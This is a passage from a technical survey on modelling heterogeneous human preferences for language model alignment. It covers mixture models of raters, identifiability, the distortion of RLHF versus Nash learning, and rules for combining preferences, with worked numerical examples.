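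The analyst chooses the shape of the distribution. With a normal distribution, some raters can like warmth and others can dislike it. A lognormal distribution contains only positive values, so choosing it means assuming that everyone likes warmth to some degree. Economists use it when they know the direction of an effect, such as people's dislike of higher prices. If 31% of raters dislike warmth, a lognormal model can explain their choices only as noise.

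In 2000, Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) explains that this flexibility comes from adding powers and products of the features, of arbitrarily high degree. Suppose length is the only feature, and three responses have lengths of 0, 1 and 2. A rater with coefficient v picks the medium-length response with probability exp(v) / (1 + exp(v) + exp(2v)), which never exceeds one third, so no distribution of v can make it the favourite of half the raters. Adding squared length as a feature removes this limit, because raters can then like the medium-length response best.

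For a fixed set of responses, the same paper proves that the approximation works exactly when the responses' feature vectors are affinely independent. For three responses, this means that the vectors do not lie on a straight line. The three lengths fail this condition, but adding squared length as a second feature satisfies it.

The theorem does not guarantee that a particular mixed logit, with a few features and normal coefficients, is close to the truth, or that a developer's data can reveal the right one. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) points out that the model's great flexibility makes it hard to identify and estimate. The theorem also covers only random utility, so it excludes raters who choose B more often after someone adds a worse response to the menu.

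### What anonymous comparisons leave open

A 58–42 split in favour of B could come from 100 raters who all lean slightly towards B, or from two camps with firm, opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that many raters have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. If 16% firmly prefer B and the other 84% pick at random, B gets 16 + 42 = 58% of the votes.

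Their analysis codes a vote for B as +1 and a vote for A as −1, so the average vote, μ, is 0.16. Each rater also has a personal average, the mean of the answers they would give if asked many times. The variance of these personal averages, τ, measures lasting disagreement. With one anonymous comparison per rater, even unlimited data determine only μ. In this example, τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.97, and the share of raters without a preference anywhere from 0 to 84%, although they cannot both be high. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the raters' average utility either.

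Asking the same raters the same question again reveals τ:

τ = average of (first answer × second answer) − μ²

τ is also twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree and how often one rater, asked twice, gives different answers. With a 58–42 split, two different raters disagree 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 48.7% of the time. If everyone leans slightly towards B, each rater changes their answer just as often, so τ is zero. If raters form two firm camps, nobody changes their answer and τ is 0.97. If raters change their answer 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.487 − 0.2) = 0.57.

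The formula assumes that a rater's taste stays the same and that the first answer does not influence the second. Raters who remember what they chose and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do, so a developer should leave time between the two questions. Repeating a question also cannot distinguish a rater who wavers from one who has no preference, but offering "no preference" as an answer can.

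Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which each question involved noise, lasting disagreement or missing preferences, with the same split of votes in all three cases. They could classify the cases barely better than chance from anonymous comparisons alone. They could identify all three reliably only when they both repeated questions and offered a "no preference" option.

### Data that separate the types

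Repeating one question shows how much raters disagree about it, but not which preferences go together. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that developers need comparisons of three responses, rather than pairs, to identify unobserved types of rater.

Under strong assumptions, pairwise comparisons can be enough to determine the types in a mixture. With n responses, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with one observable vote share. A mixture of two Bradley-Terry types has n − 1 free scores per type and one population share, or 2n − 1 unknowns. Four responses give six vote shares for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five responses give ten vote shares for nine unknowns. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) that with five or more responses,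 anonymous pairwise comparisons determine both types, except in rare special cases. The proof assumes unlimited data on every pair, exactly two types and exactly logistic noise within each type.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' negative result for pairs concerns a different model, a probit with correlated noise. With three responses, the model has four unknowns after the analyst fixes the location and scale of the utilities, but pairs provide only three vote shares. Adding responses does not help, because the unknowns always outnumber the pairs. The two-type result avoids this problem only because the logistic assumption provides the missing information.

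Asking raters for the best of three responses adds two more independent numbers, giving five numbers to solve for four unknowns. From these, the researchers recover the average utilities and correlations. A developer with many responses doesn't need to study every group of three. The number of groups needed grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, instead of the cube.

Rankings of three responses may still be too short to identify latent types. Li and colleagues give an example in which half the raters rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each rater ranks only three of the four, a population split evenly between the rankings A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same data. In the first population, people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. No ranking of three responses can reveal this difference,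 because none contains all four.

Even when only three responses exist and every rater ranks all of them, two Plackett-Luce types can be ambiguous. The following two mixtures, built with a method from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, give every ranking of three responses L, M and N the same probability:

| Mixture | Share of raters | Strength of L | Strength of M | Strength of N |
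|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69.6% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| First | 30.4% | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | 80.4% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | 19.6% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both mixtures put L first in 42.1% of rankings, second in 30.0% and last in 27.9%. But the larger type gives L the lowest score in the first mixture and the highest in the second. A developer who trained the system towards the larger type's favourite would therefore choose L under the second mixture but not under the first, even though no amount of this data could distinguish the two mixtures.

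Zhao and colleagues prove that such ambiguities exist whenever the number of responses is less than twice the number of types. Rankings of four responses are enough to identify two types. With longer rankings, ambiguity usually arises only in rare special cases. With eight responses, this weaker guarantee holds for up to six types. An earlier study fitted four types to Irish ballots with five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit those ballots equally well.

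Although the 100-rater example has only three responses, its two-type fit is unique because three of the six possible rankings never occur. Few real datasets would be missing half the rankings.

### Estimating a spread of preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring mixed logit to language model training. They let only one quantity vary, the choice sharpness η, which is how strongly a rater's choice probabilities respond to a difference in scores:

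P(y over z) = average over η of σ(η × (s(y) − s(z)))

As in DPO, the score s(y) is the log of the ratio of y's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed η, which was 0.1 in these experiments. MixDPO instead learns a distribution of η along with the policy. The distribution is either gamma or lognormal, so η is always positive.

The researchers trained two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and HH. With the gamma distribution, the variance of η fell quickly on HH and more slowly on the other two, and was generally highest on Community Alignment. They take this as evidence that the strength of raters' preferences varies less in HH, which came from a smaller pool of annotators and covers fewer values.

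This measure needs a cautious reading because η is always positive, so every rater in the model ranks the responses in the same order. Averaging the logistic curve over η produces another increasing curve. For pairwise data, MixDPO therefore amounts to a single set of scores with a learned link function, and it cannot fit the 100-rater example. McFadden and Train's theorem, which the paper cites, does not apply to such a restricted mixture. The paper describes the model as measuring how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not whether they disagree about what quality is.

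The training objective also treats each comparison separately and ignores which answers came from the same person, so the estimated spread of preference strength depends only on the shape of the curve. If half the raters are decisive and half click at random, even an excellent response will win only about 75% of its comparisons, and the estimated spread will be wide. It would be just as wide if every rater clicked at random half the time.

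The variance of η is also hard to compare between datasets because the data do not fix the scale of the scores. Doubling the scores would halve every η and divide the variance by four. The average η was also lower on HH, so the lower variance there may partly reflect a difference in scale. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better comparison.

### Recovering known groups from rankings

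Li and colleagues' MoPLEx fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, with a separate set of trainable weights for each type on top of one language model. They tested it on data with known groups. In UltraFeedback, a dataset with four ranked responses per prompt, the groups were four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. The researchers chose 3,612 training rankings from cases where the criteria disagreed, and MoPLEx had to infer which criterion produced each ranking.

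Four responses are too few to guarantee that four types can be told apart. The method therefore generates extra responses with the untrained model and places them, unordered, below the ranked ones. This placement matched the scores from a model trained on each criterion for just over 81% of the extra responses. Because nobody ranked the extra responses, their placement is an assumption and adds no evidence about preferences.

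The table shows how often each method identified the right criterion for a held-out ranking (guessing would give about 25%) and how often it ordered a pair of responses correctly.

| Method | Criterion identified | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one set of scores | – | 58.2% |
| Three earlier Bradley-Terry mixtures | 26.6–27.2% | 57.7–60.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| MoPLEx, one type only | – | 65.5% |
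| MoPLEx, no generated responses | – | 70.7% |
| MoPLEx, rankings split into pairs | – | 71.6% |

Allowing several types of rater improved accuracy by 9.5 percentage points over the one-type version. Using Plackett-Luce instead of pairs added only 3.4 points, so the ranking formula accounts for little of the lead over the earlier mixtures. On truthfulness, however, MoPLEx ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, slightly below DPO's 72.2%.

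The researchers tested MoPLEx on 12 demographic profiles from Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons. It identified the right profile 57.1% of the time and ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly. The earlier mixtures ordered between 49.6% and 53.2% correctly, close to guessing and worse than DPO's 57.7%. A mixture that finds the wrong groups can therefore predict preferences less accurately than a model with no groups. In both tests the researchers set the number of types to the true number, which a developer with real raters would not know.

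### Several orderings within one language model

Mixtures can also describe the choices a language model makes when comparing things. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which joke was funnier, which US city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each model compared every pair many times, with four wordings and both orders of presentation.

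If a model had a single set of scores, then whenever A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. This holds for any increasing link function. For nearly every model and task, there were more violations than sampling noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

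They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings, each with its own chance of a random answer. To test it, they repeatedly left out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicted those comparisons from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering for most combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway-car dilemmas.

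The mixture fitted to human answers to the same dilemmas had three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors protecting doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68), and it had no equivalent of the second.

Average rankings hid differences among the component orderings. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar average rankings in the dilemmas, but some of their component orderings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had dissimilar averages but shared some components. A user sees only one answer at a time, and that answer may reflect an ordering quite different from the model's average.

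### Signs of a bad mixture

#### Too many types

Adding types never worsens the best possible fit to the existing data, so analysts penalize extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 × log-likelihood + number of parameters × log(number of raters), and lower values are better. In the 100-rater example, BIC is 345 for one Plackett-Luce type, 238 for two and 252 for three. It rises with the third type because the extra parameters add to the penalty without improving the fit.

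Larger datasets rarely give such a clear answer. Pearce, Lipman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Statistical Models Capture Mamdani's Success?*, fitted up to six voter types to 1,071,081 ranked ballots from New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary. They used the Benter model, a version of Plackett-Luce that allows more randomness at lower ranks. BIC improved as they added types, but more slowly after two. A stricter criterion, which also penalizes overlap between types, was best at four and nearly as good at three. They chose three for simplicity. Two of those three types favour Zohran Mamdani and then Brad Lander, and differ mainly in how strongly they prefer one to the other, so an analyst could reasonably treat them as one.

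An estimate near the maximum number of types is another warning. Chawla and colleagues measure the effective number of orderings, in which an ordering with little weight counts as less than one. It is about 2.6 for the humans, whose orderings have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. It is 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the dilemmas, close to the limit of five. In simulations, their method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, so the DeepSeek result is better evidence against a single ordering than for any particular five.

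#### Types that track mistakes

A type may consist of careless answers rather than answers that reflect a distinct preference. One sign is that the type's scores are all nearly equal, which suggests that its members choose at random. Asking raters the same question more than once is a more direct check, because careless raters often contradict themselves, while people with an unusual but firm preference do not.

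However, some mistakes are consistent and will pass this check. In the task on city sizes, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the largest one. These orderings reflect confusion about a fact, yet the same fitting procedure finds competing values in the dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise can look like several orderings, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the components they found.

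#### Unstable results

Expectation-maximization can stop at a poor solution. If both types start with identical scores, the algorithm splits every rater between them in the same proportions, so both types receive the same update. It then never separates them and returns the single Plackett-Luce fit. Analysts therefore try several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

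If runs with similar likelihoods give different types, the data probably cannot distinguish between them. Good average accuracy can hide this. Li and colleagues ran EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues' mixture method, on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. Its average accuracy was stable at 59.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across seeds, but the standard deviation was 8.3 points on helpfulness and 7.4 on honesty.

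The assumed distribution can matter as much as the starting point. In Imai and colleagues' experiments on HH, models trained with a lognormal spread of η did slightly better than ordinary DPO, while those trained with a gamma spread did much worse. The two versions also use different numerical methods, which may explain part of the gap. A developer should refit the mixture with another plausible distribution before treating the estimated spread as a fact about the raters.

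## Turning a mixture into one target

The two-type mixture fitted to the 100-rater example reproduces the rankings exactly, but a developer still needs a rule for choosing what the AI should prefer. One simple rule is to choose the largest type's favourite. With two types, the larger type is the 58 raters who put A last, and its favourite is C. A three-type mixture fits just as well, but its largest type is the 42 raters who favour A, so the same rule picks A.

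Averaging the fitted scores over the types does not avoid the problem. A logit score is a utility multiplied by the choice sharpness η, so raters who answer more consistently get larger scores for the same utilities and count for more in the average. For these 100 raters, the average does not exist, because A's supporters always follow their ranking, so the best-fitting gaps between their scores are infinite.

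### Four rules for combining preferences

Average utility is the mean of how much each rater values a response. Equal gains count the same whoever receives them, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, although most users would vote against it.

Shirali and colleagues defend average utility with a mathematical argument. A rater's choices depend only on differences in utility, so many sets of utilities fit the same choices. The researchers look for ways of combining utilities that rank responses identically for all of these sets. They prove that only weighted sums qualify under weak conditions. Weighting all raters equally gives the average. The researchers consider unequal weights hard to justify in general, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

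Other rules favour equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that everyone values at 2 with one that half the raters value at 3 and the other half at 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, the product of the utilities, is higher for the first response because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1. The argument for this rule is that it protects people from being sacrificed for a larger gain for others.

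The product depends on where each person's zero lies. If we add 10 to both utilities of the less satisfied half, the products become 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, so the second response wins, even though nobody would choose differently between the two responses. Shirali and colleagues' theorem excludes this rule for that reason, along with the rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off type. A developer who wants to use either rule must first define zero utility, for example as the value of receiving no answer.

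The majority winner requires no utilities. It is appealing because most raters would vote to keep it against any single alternative. But it ignores how strongly raters feel, so in the Pell Grant example it leaves the grant out. A majority winner also may not exist. Suppose 45 raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, 35 rank them Y, Z, X, and 20 rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 65 to 35, Y beats Z by 80 to 20, and Z beats X by 55 to 45, so every response loses to another.

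A lottery over responses can resolve such a cycle. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that, if one response is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, a random rater will prefer the maximal lottery's response at least half the time. For these 100 raters, the maximal lottery gives X 60%, Y 10% and Z 30%. Against X, it gains 3 points from Z's 10-point win (0.3 × 10) and loses 3 points from Y's 30-point defeat (0.1 × 30), so the two cancel. Its gains and losses against Y and Z also cancel.

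A chatbot can carry out such a lottery by varying its answers to the same question. Halpern and colleagues consider it an advantage that the target records the disagreement instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. Exact duplicates of a response do not affect a maximal lottery, though near-duplicates can. If a majority winner exists, the lottery gives it all the probability, so a response preferred by 49% of people may get none.

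### The same rankings with different utilities

B is the majority winner in the 100-rater example, but the rankings alone don't determine whether B also has the highest average utility. The table shows two sets of utilities that produce the same rankings. Each triple lists a rater's utilities for their first, second and third choices.

| Raters | Ranking | Equal spacing | Unequal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
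| 42 | A, B, C | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| 33 | C, B, A | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0 |
| 25 | B, C, A | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 |

With equal spacing, B's average utility is 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. C averages 0.455 and A averages 0.42. With unequal spacing, the 75 raters who rank B second get almost nothing from it, and its average falls to 0.325. C rises to 0.555, because the 25 raters who rank it second like it nearly as much as their favourite. A stays at 0.42.

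| Rule | Equal spacing | Unequal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | B | C |
| Product of utilities, one response | B | B |
| Product of utilities, lottery allowed | B | A 42%, C 58% |
| Majority winner | B | B |
| Maximal lottery | B | B |

When the developer must pick a single response, the product rule always picks B, because A and C are each worth zero to at least one group. Allowing a lottery changes its choice in the second case. If the developer gives A 42% of the time and C 58% of the time, the three groups get expected utilities of 0.42, 0.58 and 0.52, for an average of about 0.50. Always giving C has a higher average, 0.555, but gives the 42 raters in the first group zero utility.

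A developer who has only the rankings cannot tell the two cases apart. Any procedure that picks a single response from these rankings must therefore pick the same one in both cases, and in at least one case that response will not have the highest average utility. The pooled Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce fits rank B first, which is best in the first case and worst in the second. The first-choice model ranks A first, although A is not the best response in either case.

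### Why anonymous comparisons do not fix average utility

Noisy choices contain some information about strength of preference. A rater who chooses A over B 98% of the time probably feels more strongly than one who does so 60% of the time. If every rater answered the same question many times, a developer could convert each rater's choice rate into a utility gap and average the gaps. With one anonymous answer per rater, the developer sees only the average choice rate, and because the link function is nonlinear, converting that average does not give the average gap.

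Suppose η = 1 and 20% of raters value A four units above B, while the other 80% value B 0.49 units above A. The first group chooses A 98.2% of the time and the second 37.9%, so A wins 0.2 × 98.2% + 0.8 × 37.9% = 50% of comparisons. On average, raters value A 0.41 units above B. If we swap the names of the two responses, the average favours B by 0.41 and the vote is still 50–50. A population in which everyone is indifferent would also split evenly.

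The same construction works for any link function that is not a straight line. Any such function has two utility gaps for which the average choice probability differs from the probability at the average gap. A population split between those two gaps has the same vote share as a population with one shared gap, but a different average utility. Halpern and colleagues conclude that only a linear link would let a developer reliably find the response with the highest average utility. The problem arises with just two responses, and adding more raters does not reduce it.

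### How much average utility a method can lose

Failing to identify the best response matters less if the chosen one is nearly as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility obtained

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means raters get half of what they could have had. In the 100-rater example, choosing B has a distortion of 1 with equal spacing and 0.555 / 0.325 = 1.71 with unequal spacing. A method's distortion is its worst ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited data.

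If raters always followed their rankings, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. In the 100-rater example, A's average could stay at 0.42 while everyone valued B at almost nothing, including its 25 supporters, who would be almost indifferent between all three responses. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that raters choose with noise. Each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the rater prefers x to y with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), with the same η for everyone. Raters who are nearly indifferent then choose nearly at random, so their choices cannot look like firm support for B.

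Their main bound is:

D(η) = (η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

It equals 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. When η is small, the logistic curve is almost straight over the range of possible utility gaps, so average utility can be nearly recovered from vote shares. When η is large, vote shares give less information about average utility, because raters with moderate and strong preferences both choose the response they prefer almost every time.

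The researchers compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to maximize how often raters prefer its responses to those of whichever policy does best against it. For a single prompt, with no limit on how far the policy can drift from its starting point, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers approximate this solution by training a policy against its own earlier or current outputs. Nash learning never converts raters' preferences into a single reward, so it can represent preference cycles.

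| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on drift | Worst-case distortion, limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | at least D(η) | at least D(η) |
| Nash learning | D(η) | D(η) |
| RLHF and DPO | between about η and D(η)² | can grow exponentially with η |

When η is large, the worst case for RLHF without a drift limit is at least η. D(η) is then close to η/2, so RLHF's worst case is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

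#### Why no method can do better

The lower bound comes from a population in which every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. A small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values that response at 0 and all others at a tiny amount, such as 0.01. With η = 5 and a minority of 2.47%, the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one.

The special response has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. But the data would be the same if a different response were the special one. A method that uses only one comparison per rater therefore can't do better than choosing at random, and with many responses it will almost always choose the wrong one.

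With several comparisons per rater, the minority's answers would form a pattern that could reveal the special response. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method, including RLHF and Nash learning, that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority vote. A slight change to the population makes the special response narrowly lose every majority vote, so these methods give it little probability even though it has the highest average utility.

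#### Why Nash learning reaches the bound

The proof that Nash learning never does worse uses one inequality. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(η × (u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η × (L × u − ℓ × v)

Here L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η is its average slope between no preference and the strongest possible preference. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over raters gives the same expression with each utility replaced by its average.

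Let u be a rater's utility from the Nash policy and v the utility from the best available policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, including the best one, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. Therefore, L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η).

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning prepares a policy for an adversarial opponent, which makes it more pessimistic than training on a reward, and questions whether that objective suits generative models. The pessimism produces the guarantee, because the opponents include the best policy. A developer who cares more about typical populations than the worst one has less reason to accept that pessimism.

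#### Ranking rules compared

Later work narrowed the gap between the methods. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) studies raters who each have their own utilities and produce full rankings according to Plackett-Luce. It proves that the Borda rule's distortion is at most 2 × D(η), which is lower than D(η)² once η exceeds about 3.8. The Copeland rule, which corresponds to training on majority labels, has the same upper bound.

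Choosing the response with the most first choices does much worse. Its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with η until the number of responses limits it, because many similar good answers can split the vote and let a less valuable answer win. Picking a rater at random and serving that person's favourite also does poorly, with distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses. If a developer wants high average utility and has full rankings, these results favour using the whole ranking over fitting a model to first choices alone.

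### When training must stay close to the starting model

Limiting how far a policy can drift from the starting policy changes which responses it can choose, and so which errors in the reward matter. The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the starting policy generates.

Take η = 10 and three responses, P, Q and R. Nearly all raters value R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0, but two in 10,000 value Q at 1 and the others at 0. P's average utility is therefore about 0.1 and Q's is 0.0002. Suppose R appears in the comparison data 50,000 times as often as P or Q, so almost every comparison involving P or Q is against R. Both nearly always lose, but Q wins 2.5 times in 10,000 and P wins 2.2, because the few raters who value Q almost always choose it over R. RLHF therefore gives Q a higher reward than P.

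Without a drift limit, this error would be harmless, because R has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the starting policy almost never produces R and splits evenly between P and Q, a moderate drift limit lets training move probability freely between P and Q while keeping R rare. RLHF then moves towards Q, whose average utility is 500 times lower than P's. Nash learning compares only policies within the limit, which also rarely produce R, so the direct comparison between P and Q decides the result.

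The setup is extreme, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, argues that the distortion comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting policy. The paper analyses RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range. In a representative setting, it finds that the distortion is roughly η times the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the starting policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. A summary of the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

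A developer can reduce this risk by asking raters to compare responses from the model about to be trained. Reusing comparisons of other models' responses makes a mismatch more likely. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed η, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Leaderboards break this independence when they deliberately pair new or highly ranked models more often.

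All these bounds concern the worst possible population. With a distortion bound of 5, real users may get more than a fifth of the available utility, and a method with a better bound can do worse on a particular dataset. The bounds also assume that everyone's utilities share one scale and one η. If some raters are more decisive than others, even a perfect estimate of each person's choice probabilities would not show whose preferences are stronger.

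### What richer data allow

#### Repeated answers

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each rater must answer the same question for a developer to rank options by average utility. It assumes that η is known and that the repeated answers are independent. The obvious method, averaging estimates of each rater's utility gap, underestimates strong preferences if every estimate is restricted to the possible range. The number of repeats it needs can then grow as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options.

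One of their better methods replaces each rater's estimate with:

(H(W) − H(d − W)) / η

Here d is the number of answers, W is how often the rater chose A, and H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H(0) = 0. With three answers and η = 1, a rater who always chooses A contributes 1.83, and one who chooses it twice contributes 0.5. In the population above, where 20% of raters strongly prefer A and the vote splits evenly, the average contribution is zero with one or two answers per rater, 0.014 with three, and 0.155 with ten. These averages are all below the true value of 0.41, but three answers per rater are enough to get the sign right, given enough raters.

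For this method, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on that rate. A randomised version needs only a constant number of answers per rater on average. Even a few answers per rater may be hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao report that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average.

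#### Labels linked to raters

Shirali and colleagues study how to change DPO so that it trains towards average utility. Their first method needs only pairs of answers from the same person. Such pairs show how much the utility gap varies between raters, and the method uses this variance to correct the predicted vote share:

vote share ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

The second derivative σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Standard DPO omits the last term, so it treats disagreement as a weak shared preference. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation with three types of rater, it shifted the policy from the compromise responses DPO favoured towards those with the highest average utility.

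Their second method requires one label from every type of rater on each pair and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose two types have utility gaps of 3 and −1 in favour of A. The chance that both choose A is σ(3) × σ(−1), and the chance that both choose B is σ(−3) × σ(1). Dividing the first by the second gives exp(3 − 1), so the log-odds of A among unanimous pairs equal the sum of the gaps. Training on these pairs with a DPO-like loss therefore converges on the policy with the highest average utility.

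The two types agree only 29% of the time in this example, so the method discards the other 71% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that converges on the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data. This uses all the comparisons but requires more training and storage.

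They tested the second method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH prompts and responses, using simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. With anonymous labels, ordinary reward learning ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and DPO did so for 67.4%. They then resampled the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed. Training on these unanimous labels raised the figures to 93.9% and 71.7%, but collecting them this way from real people would be expensive.

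#### Known groups

A system that knows something about its users does not have to give them all the same response. In the 100-rater example, a chatbot that knew each user's group could give everyone their favourite, which would yield an average utility of 1 under either set of utilities. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that personalised answers narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

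*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as older users and parents. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. With enough data, every group gets the D(η) guarantee relative to the best single lottery for that group, whereas ordinary Nash learning guarantees it only for the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the worst case is no better than with ordinary Nash learning.

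They also measured distortion on real ratings from 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. The learning methods were trained on one simulated comparison per person, and the utility obtained was calculated from other people's ratings. For each method, they recorded the distortion in whichever of six groups fared worst. When raters always chose the coffee they had rated higher, this distortion averaged 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 for the group-based method. D(η) is infinite for such raters, so the theory gave no guarantee in this case. At η = 4, where D(η) is 2.07, the group-based method averaged 1.09.

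Serving the four coffees with equal probability, without any learning, gave 1.12, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning (lower is better). Learning a single lottery for everyone raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several of the groups. The researchers chose the groups partly because some had different tastes from the population, so the gap may be larger than it would be for randomly chosen groups.

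## Comparing and choosing models on real rankings

Two standard models can rank the responses in the 100-rater example in opposite orders. A developer with full rankings can measure how often this happens on real data without asking raters anything new. Few such measurements exist for AI responses. Most of the available evidence compares voting rules, which also helps in comparing models because a rule such as the Borda count gives nearly the same order as its corresponding model.

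### Measuring disagreement

The comparison has four steps:

1. Fit every candidate model to the same rankings, separately for each prompt.
2. Count the prompts on which two models put different responses first. If this happens on 120 of 1,000 prompts, the top-change rate is 12%.
3. For each prompt, find the share of response pairs that the two models order differently. This is the Kendall distance. Four responses form six pairs, and the orders D, C, A, B and D, B, C, A disagree on two of them (B against C and B against A), so the distance is 2/6, or 33%. A pair that one model leaves tied counts as half a reversal.
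4. Resample the raters, refit a single model, and compute both measures between the new fit and the original one. This shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

The two measures can differ widely. If two models rank ten responses identically except that the top two are swapped, the top response changes but the Kendall distance is only 1/45, or about 2%.

In the 100-rater example, the first-choice and Bradley-Terry models rank the responses in opposite orders, so they pick different top responses and the distance between their rankings is 100%. We can estimate the effect of chance by drawing 100 raters at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitting each model. Under Bradley-Terry, B loses first place in about one resample in 1,000. A and C are nearly tied and swap places in about a third of resamples, so the average distance from the original ranking is about 11%.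 Under the first-choice model, A loses first place in about one resample in seven, and the average distance is about 9%. The two models therefore disagree far more than sampling error would explain.

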